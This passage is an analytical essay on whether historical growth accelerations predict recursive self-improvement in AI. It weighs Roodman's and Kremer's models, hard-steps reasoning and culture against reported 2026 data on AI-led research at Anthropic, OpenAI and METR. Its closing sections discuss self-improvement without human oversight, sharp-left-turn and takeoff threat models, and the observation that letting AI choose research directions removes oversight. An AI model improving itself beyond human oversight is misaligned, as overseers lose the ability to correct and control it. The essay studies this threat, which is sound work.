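Perhaps there were no separate speedups to count. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. A larger population therefore produces more ideas for everyone, better technology feeds more people, and those people produce still more ideas. This predicts that the population's growth rate will be proportional to its size. Kremer found support for this in long-run population figures. He also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that began with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

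Roodman uses a more general equation for output or population, y:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

If B is zero, y grows exponentially. If B is 1, as in Kremer's theory, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With any B above zero, the doubling times shrink so quickly that y becomes infinite at a definite date.

Roodman uses estimates of world output since 10,000 BC to put B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. The doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years, so the next should take 13 and the one after it 9. All the remaining doublings would take about 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model also includes random shocks and a slow decay of what people have built up, and its median date for infinite output is 2047.

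He takes the infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources. When he added natural resources to a related model and let economic activity deplete them, output shot up and then fell to zero. He also describes a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that used a similar equation to predict an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Their equation required population growth to keep speeding up, but growth has slowed since then.

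The predicted date also depends heavily on what one measures. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2175 for population to become infinite, but in its typical simulated history, income per person becomes infinite by 6600 BC. Even for output, the model errs systematically, predicting growth that is too slow for the first century of industrialization and too fast since 1960.

A smooth acceleration would weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because it needs no change of optimizer. Growth would speed up as more people searched in the same way, and farming and industry would be only bumps on a single curve. Hanson's modes fit the data better, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10% for his best smooth curve. But his model has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple curve of this kind has at most three, so it would probably fit better even if the smooth theory were true.

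### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data cannot support Kremer's claim. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains the speedup at least as well as a trend lasting thousands of years.

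DeLong's figures show how fragile the earlier trend is. They give a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the population doubled every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,140 years afterwards, so growth appears to speed up. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, one and a half times as large, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slows down. One database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of 75% for the population at that date.

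Roodman checked whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all his estimates, the oldest ones most. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But the check shifted every estimate in the same direction, so it doesn't test what happens if the one for AD 1 is too low and the estimates on either side of it are about right.

Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show an acceleration. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for a smooth trend but did not support sudden jumps. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters to adjust, and he said it fits the period since 1500, which has the best data, terribly. He also suspected that people take the jumps seriously mainly because they are used to hearing about agricultural and industrial revolutions, a familiar story that rests partly on the same poor evidence.

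People who argue for separate eras can cite differences that don't depend on population estimates, such as the equipment that settled farmers could keep and the coal that freed industry from relying on land for fuel. These differences make a change in growth rates plausible, but they do not show how large or sudden it was.

The dispute is also partly about which claim to test. Garfinkel mainly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. A B of 0.55 would contradict that but still lead to infinity. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written after this exchange, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses DeLong's data, so it adds little independent support.

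### Lists of milestones

Other writers look for a law in the dates of great events. Roodman describes an early example from 1947, in which François Meyer dated four upswings in human development to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each around 40% as long as the one before. If they kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many upswings would arrive by about 2200. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicists Theodore Modis and Alexander Panov later compiled much longer lists of events, from early life to modern technology.

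People usually plot such lists with each event's age on one axis and the gap before the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, which looks like a law of acceleration. But the gap can never exceed the event's age, because the next event is also in the past. An event from a billion years ago can have a gap of hundreds of millions of years, while one from a century ago can have a gap of at most a century. When the ages range from billions of years to decades, this limit alone pushes the points towards a line.

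People remember fewer old events than recent ones, which can make a steady rate of events look like a speedup. Suppose one important event has happened every year, and the chance that people remember it is 1.3 divided by its age in years. A list of remembered events will then contain about three from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and three from each earlier tenfold span. A typical list might include events from 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 536, 249, 115, 54, 24 and 12 years, so each is about half the one before.

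People who compile lists of milestones can make change appear to accelerate without meaning to. They may list the computer and the internet separately but treat a million years of toolmaking as one event. Measuring recent change over shorter intervals also makes it look faster.

One way to detect this bias is to compare lists from different periods. If fading memory causes the pattern, the gaps should shrink towards the date each list was written, so a list from 1900 should point to about 1900. If the acceleration is real, all the lists should point to the same date. Meyer's gaps converge about 250 years after he wrote, so fading memory alone does not explain them. But he had only four dates and chose them himself, so the pattern is weak evidence for a law.

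### What observers are bound to find

Even perfect data would have a more basic bias, because people can study the history of life only on a planet where everything needed to produce them has already happened.

Suppose producing a technological society takes three transitions, and each has a 10% chance of ever happening on a suitable planet. Only one suitable planet in 1,000 gets through all three. Every historian lives on such a planet and finds that three transitions out of three succeeded. If a fourth transition also has a 10% chance, the historians will badly overestimate that chance, because their existence required the first three transitions but not the fourth.

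When Roodman fitted his model to a million years of data, the fitted model implied a 97.8% chance that the human economy of a million years ago would never take off. He suggests that people may be looking back from one of the rare histories in which it did. Alternatively, he says, the model may be seriously incomplete, and the same parameter values may not fit the periods before and after language. When fitted to data since 10,000 BC, the model makes a takeoff almost certain.

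The physicist Brandon Carter applied this reasoning to the evolution of intelligence. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*, he thought intelligent life would ordinarily take so long to evolve that a planet's star would burn out first. In his view, our ancestors passed through several "hard steps" that would each normally take far longer than the time available.

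This leads to a surprising prediction about timing. If a step is very unlikely, its chance of happening is about the same in any million years of the habitable period. Among the few planets where all the steps happen in time, every set of dates in the right order is then about equally likely. With n steps in a habitable period of length T, the average gap is:

average gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

The same average applies to the time left after the last step. It doesn't depend on how hard each step is. If one step would normally take 100 billion years and another 10 trillion, the average wait for each will be the same on planets that complete both. Observers therefore can't infer how hard these steps were from how long they took.

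*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* dates the start of Earth's habitable period to between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago and its end to about a billion years from now, give or take half a billion. The middle values give a period of 5.2 billion years. If the last hard step came just before humans, the formula then suggests about four steps. The extreme values give a range of roughly three to nine. Hanson also gets three to nine in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias.

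The fossil record can hardly test the prediction about spacing. For five steps, the predicted gap averages about 870 million years, with a standard deviation of about 730 million. The gaps between the five fossil events that Hanson used against Yudkowsky range from 300 million to 1.7 billion years, and either extreme could easily occur if the prediction were right.

The model does not predict acceleration, though. A gap of less than 10 million years between two of five hard steps has only about a 1% chance, and language, farming and industry followed one another far too quickly to be hard steps. Hanson concludes that recent history contained only short delays and "try-once" steps. A try-once step succeeds straight away or never, so even an extremely unlikely one leaves no long wait in the record.

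Whether Carter's reasoning undermines Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth depends on how much time was available for the steps. Yudkowsky inferred from intervals of 3.2 and 1.8 million years that intelligence had not become exponentially harder to improve. If the steps had billions of years to happen, such short intervals suggest they were not hard in Carter's sense. But if conditions suited the growth of hominin brains for only a few million years, the formula would apply within that period, and observers would expect similar intervals however hard the steps were.

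Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, each new kind of life evolved fairly soon after Earth's surface became habitable for it, and humans arrived "on time". A transition that happened only once need not have been unlikely, since the first organisms to make it may have prevented others from doing the same.

If they are right, intelligent life may be more common than Carter thought, and observer selection has distorted our view of the past much less. But the dates would then mostly reflect geology, so on either account they are poor evidence of how fast the optimizer works.

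### Which claims survive

Growth can certainly speed up greatly. Nobody in this dispute denies that it did so around the Industrial Revolution, and a selection effect cannot create a speedup that never happened.

Whether large speedups recur is less certain. Farming probably brought another, though the data do not show how sudden it was. The chance of a third depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of output. Two speedups in two million years suggest a chance of about 1 in 12,500 over the next 80 years. But Hanson's modes contain about 26 doublings, and two speedups in 26 doublings suggest a chance of about 28% over the same period, if output keeps doubling every 19 years. Counting in doublings makes more sense if growth itself creates opportunities for new ways of growing. Selection bias could make both estimates too high. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive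 economic growth?* argues more cautiously that even people who distrust every detailed model should give explosive growth some probability, because the pace of growth has risen so much before. That is enough to reject the assumption that growth must stay as it is, but not to predict when a speedup would come.

The size of the next speedup is not predictable from these cases. The narrow forecast depends on including animal brains among the cases, fitting the curves in a particular way, and using a foraging growth rate that may be based on a mistake in a 1984 paper.

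The growth figures also don't show what caused growth to speed up. Separate growth modes could come from changes of optimizer or from new sources of food and energy, while a smooth acceleration could come from population alone. To choose between these explanations, we need evidence about how each change worked, which another doubling time would not provide.

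## What the precedents imply for AI that redesigns itself

The optimizer behind today's AI consists of two searches, one inside the other. The inner search is training. A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values called weights, and a training algorithm repeatedly nudges them in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. The outer search is research. People look for better training algorithms, data and architectures (ways of connecting a network's parts), and they usually try an idea on small models before trying it on a large one.

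Until recently, finished models had almost no influence on these searches, but they now help with the outer one. They help build the next model but rarely rewrite their own weights, so AI improves itself through its successors, as a genome with a new repair gene does.

### What AI already changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a kind of natural selection on software. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go into the next round. It found a better way to split up a large multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. This made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

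These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small but real case of a model speeding up the training of its successors. At 1% per round, it would take about 69 rounds to double the speed of training.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers far more of the research process. It estimates that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that a person sets a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work, and people supervise and make the final decisions. For example, when a data pipeline breaks overnight, an engineer can give Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. Claude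 was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings. Anthropic accepts that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective. The 26% is a share of the work, not a speedup. If all the work had to happen in sequence, eliminating that share would make the whole about 1.35 times as fast.

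OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents finish research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also differed by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

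In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI says it does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as such figures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities and judge the results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever but also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

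The best evidence of an overall speedup comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible.

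METR also warned that the speedup may not extend to messier tasks, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

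The delay before each speedup is more informative than its size, because the sizes measure such different quantities. A twofold speedup is more than recombination gave Cooper's bacteria, and close to the 2.5-fold rise in English productivity growth that science could explain at most. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before the company released a coding agent in February 2025, so the speedup appeared within about 20 months. In England, faster growth came more than 120 years after Newton's laws.

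It is less clear how far this counts as a change of optimizer. A better training algorithm changes the inner search. But about 30,000 agents are at work inside Anthropic at any time. If they mostly do what researchers did before, they would be more like the extra people that farming fed, adding searchers to the outer search without changing its method.

### The case for a further jump

Earlier changes to the optimizer had to arise by accident and, in biology, usually had to help immediately. AI researchers can choose a goal and accept worse results along the way. In Peck and Waxman's extreme case, evolution got stuck because any single further change was harmful. An engineer in the same position could make ten changes together, but would still have to work out which changes to make.

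Software also spreads far faster than genes, and a small experiment can take only hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude rewrites a small model's training code to run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer version of Claude made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

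Full-scale tests are slower, because researchers may not know whether an idea works on a large model until they have trained one. The room for improvement also varies. In July METR (2026) reported preliminary attempts by agents to speed up NanoGPT, a small language model whose training code many people have already worked to improve. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the agents' "expenditure horizon", its measure of how far they can take this kind of work, at no more than $3,000. Gains are probably easier in code that has had less attention.

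The gains from improvements to training might also multiply. Two changes that each halve the computing power needed for a given result would together cut it to a quarter. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement, apparently Anthropic's, that these "compute multipliers" stack and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself, faster and faster. But they may not keep stacking. Rokyta and colleagues found that pairs of useful mutations in a virus helped less than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, two changes to training may remove the same inefficiency, in which case the second adds little.

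An AI could in principle revise every part of the process, including the way it tests its own changes. At present, people still hold several parts:

| Part of the optimizer | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Writes and speeds up much of it | Say what the code must achieve |
| Data | Writes and grades some of it | Decide what models should learn |
| Experiments | Runs many and proposes some | Choose problems and decide which results to trust |
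| Chips | Has improved a circuit in a Google chip | Design most of the chip and manufacture it |
| Priorities and release | Gives advice | Decide |

People may keep some of these parts on purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, writes that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about controlling their models. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that each company set limits based partly on how well its models predict text, and not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. An agreement like this could not have held back any of the earlier optimizers. Yudkowsky's premise that self-improving AI would have no protected level is therefore partly a prediction about what people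 will allow.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use humans as a precedent for the power of general intelligence. Natural selection never prepared anyone to reach the Moon, but the abilities that helped people survive on the savannah also let them build rockets. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could surpass humans in general intelligence, with the added advantages that they run faster, can be copied and can improve their own design. They also argue that a process that rewards one thing can produce minds that want something else. For example, selection favoured a taste for energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners without calories.

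An argument from humans alone avoids the problem of counting epochs in the history of life. But it depends much more on what caused the human speedup, and the main objections concern that cause.

### Power without wisdom

Hanson argued in 2008 that an AI able to change its own meta level may still be far from knowing how to do so usefully. People, for example, have been able to edit genes for years, but nobody knows which edits would produce a much better brain.

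One reply is that a good test can take the place of wisdom. Finding AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication routine did not require understanding why it was faster. The French students improved their wheels without understanding them any better, and natural selection involves no understanding. A test can take the place of wisdom when each trial uses few resources and the test measures the right thing. Training speed is easy to measure, whereas the value of a research programme may take years to become clear. METR's finding of a twofold speedup also covers only tasks that are easy to specify.

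Another reply is that AI may acquire the missing judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had made a bad decision while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how things had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. It chose the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but it does suggest that newer models are better at choosing a next step.

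A model can also do well on a problem it did not choose. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours. But people had picked the question and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

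Hanson's objection is therefore weaker for well-defined problems than it was in 2008. It still applies to choosing what to work on, which Anthropic describes as the main gap between its current models and a model that could design its own successor.

### Whether evolution was trying to build engineers

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that the most powerful AI is likely to be preceded by a series of slightly weaker systems, each of which already changes the world. His "slow" takeoff would still be very fast, but he rejects the idea that AI will leap suddenly from mattering little to dominating everything. The human precedent seems to count against him, because humans have built spacecraft while chimpanzees, their close relatives, have almost no technology.

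Christiano answers with the changing selection pressures argument, that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. A passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that simple changes to chimpanzees could therefore have made them much better at making tools, doing science or building up culture. Evolution did select for leaving offspring, and by that measure the early steps towards humans may have been quite gradual. AI companies pursue usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more smoothly than technology did in human evolution.

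A reply to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that such changes probably existed, since humans evolved. It says the important question for AI is whether human developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Anthropic's code test shows that a 52-fold gain can remain in code that a skilled person would improve fourfold in an afternoon. But that code was for a small model, and NanoGPT suggests that large gains are scarcer where many people have already looked.

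The claim that companies train directly for usefulness also has a weakness. Kaplan explains that models first learn to predict text, and that only a second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches them to solve scientific problems, write code and be helpful. The first stage resembles evolution because it rewards one thing and produces other abilities along the way. Some of those abilities could appear suddenly, although companies test for useful ones and would try to develop them as soon as they noticed them.

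So far, AI progress looks more like acceleration than a leap. Anthropic says that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That raises the yearly increase from about 3.3-fold to about eightfold. This fits Christiano's view, though a steady trend before a jump would look the same.

### Whether AI has already had its human moment

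Pope (2023), an AI researcher, rejects the precedent altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many fields at once, as human abilities did. Pope explains the human case by arguing that much of what animals learned was lost when they died, until culture allowed some of it to reach the next generation.

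He roughly estimates the speedup. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives as culture, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The calculation treats an adjustment in one brain as equal to a generation of selection across a whole species, and its figure of one in 10,000 is a guess. If only one part in a million survives, the ratio falls to about 1,200. Perreault's sixfold figure for artefacts is much lower, though it doesn't measure the growth of knowledge. But Pope's explanation needs only a large ratio, and culture is faster by all of these estimates.

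He argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one long training run, and everything the network learns stays in its weights. They start each new model from scratch, but they train it with much more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering their training would add little.

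Pope also considers systems that, like evolution, run one learning process inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process as on the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. To reproduce the human jump in the same way, a developer would have to make the inner process billions of times more powerful and then leave it unsupervised.

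He concludes that if we understand why humans took off, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, we can learn nothing from human evolution about AI's pace. That condition is hard to meet. Chimpanzees and bumblebees can also pass on skills, so humans were not the first to do so, and researchers still disagree about what made human culture accumulate. The idea that each individual's learning is lost to the next also fits AI in use better than AI in training. When an agent works out how to fix an unusual fault, the next agent doesn't know the solution unless someone saves it in notes, code or training data. In August 2026 Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions, and much of whatever they learned may have been lost in this way. Most of those decisions were probably routine, so keeping the lessons need not produce a speedup like the one in humans.

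Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other means. AI could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time it contributes more than people do. AI could also seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing its own biology experiments. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance. AI has clearly begun contributing to AI research since he wrote, and METR's twofold speedup is the kind of effect he described.

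### Copying or redesign

These disagreements depend on which part of the human change mattered most. If it was accurate copying and large, connected populations, then the important developments in AI are the ones that let many agents keep and share what they find. AI could speed up a great deal this way without redesigning itself. Hanson's view is consistent with this, since he expects the next big speedup to come from a better way of spreading innovations.

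Henrich's model gives a rough idea of the effect of better copying. Among 30,000 human learners, a fairly simple skill improves by about 3.9β per generation, where β is how much the learners' results vary. Software can be copied without loss, and if that removes the whole shortfall in copying, the rate rises to 10.9β, nearly three times the human rate. Having ten times as many agents would then raise the rate by only about another fifth.

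But 30,000 copies of one model may make the same guesses and overlook the same possibilities. If their results varied only a third as much as those of human learners, they would lose the advantage of perfect copying. Sharing should therefore help most among agents that differ, perhaps because of their training or the problems they have worked on.

Anthropic's agents already pass tasks to one another and correct one another's mistakes through a shared messaging system. The agents that closed 97% of the gap in the safety project also shared their findings. We can't tell from that project how much sharing helped, because Anthropic compared the agents with two people who worked perhaps 80 hours between them over about a week, and the agents had ten times as many hours. A better experiment would give the same agents the same number of hours with and without messages, just as Cooper compared results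 with and without recombination.

If the design of the brain mattered most, AI's ability to change its own architecture and training matters much more than it otherwise would. Worden estimates that only a few percent of the human brain's design is unique to humans. This would then be alarming, because it would mean that a few small changes to an existing design had enormous effects. A modest change to an AI's architecture might also have enormous effects, and AI could search for such a change much faster than evolution did.

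Modern skulls appeared before modern behaviour, which counts against explaining the human speedup by brain design alone, but the evidence favours brains and culture improving each other. If they did, we can't learn from the human case how much either would achieve separately. AI developers are also changing the counterparts of both at once, so they may have the same difficulty explaining their own speedup.

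The other precedents point to different parts of the process. If science is the best guide, automated experiments matter most, because they change how people find out which ideas are true. If farming is the best guide, computing power matters most, and AI progress will speed up largely because there are more searchers looking for improvements. Sex suggests that combining improvements from separate teams will bring quick but modest gains, with smaller gains where the improvements overlap.

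### What earlier speedups had to wait for

Better optimizers often took a long time to show their effects because something else was missing. AI already has much of what was missing then:

| Condition | Earlier example | AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Many searchers in contact | Stone Age groups that kept or lost skills | Has the numbers and contact; may lack variety |
| Accumulated knowledge | The physics that Einstein built on | Has it, from human writing |
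| Accurate copying | DNA repair, writing | Has it for weights and code; often lacks it for lessons from single tasks |
| Immediate payoff | Chromosomes, which reduced competition between genes | Has it, but may not need it if investors will wait |
| Energy and materials | Coal | Needs ever more chips and electricity |
| A test of what is better | Controlled experiments | Has it for code; mostly lacks it for choosing problems |

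The first two rows are the main reason not to expect a delay like the one that followed the appearance of modern skulls. Unlike the first people with modern brains, a new AI model starts with much of what people have written, and a company can run thousands of copies on its first day. But where people have already made the easy discoveries, the remaining ones may be harder, so a better search doesn't guarantee faster progress.

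Energy and materials are harder to copy than software. Anthropic lists chip factories, electricity grids and the connections between chips among the things that could stall progress, although METR found that a shortage of computing power or data wasn't holding the company back in 2026. The need for immediate benefit is less of a constraint than it was for genes, because an AI company can work for years on a change that doesn't help yet, provided the company doesn't run out of money or fall too far behind its competitors.

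Without a good test for choosing research problems, people remain involved, which limits the speedup. If choosing directions and judging results make up 5% of the original work, and people do that part no faster than before, research can go at most 20 times as fast even if AI does everything else instantly. People could spend more of their day on that part, or companies could hire more people to do it, but Anthropic already expects human code review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Letting AI make these decisions would remove the limit, but it would also remove much of the oversight that Kaplan wants to keep.
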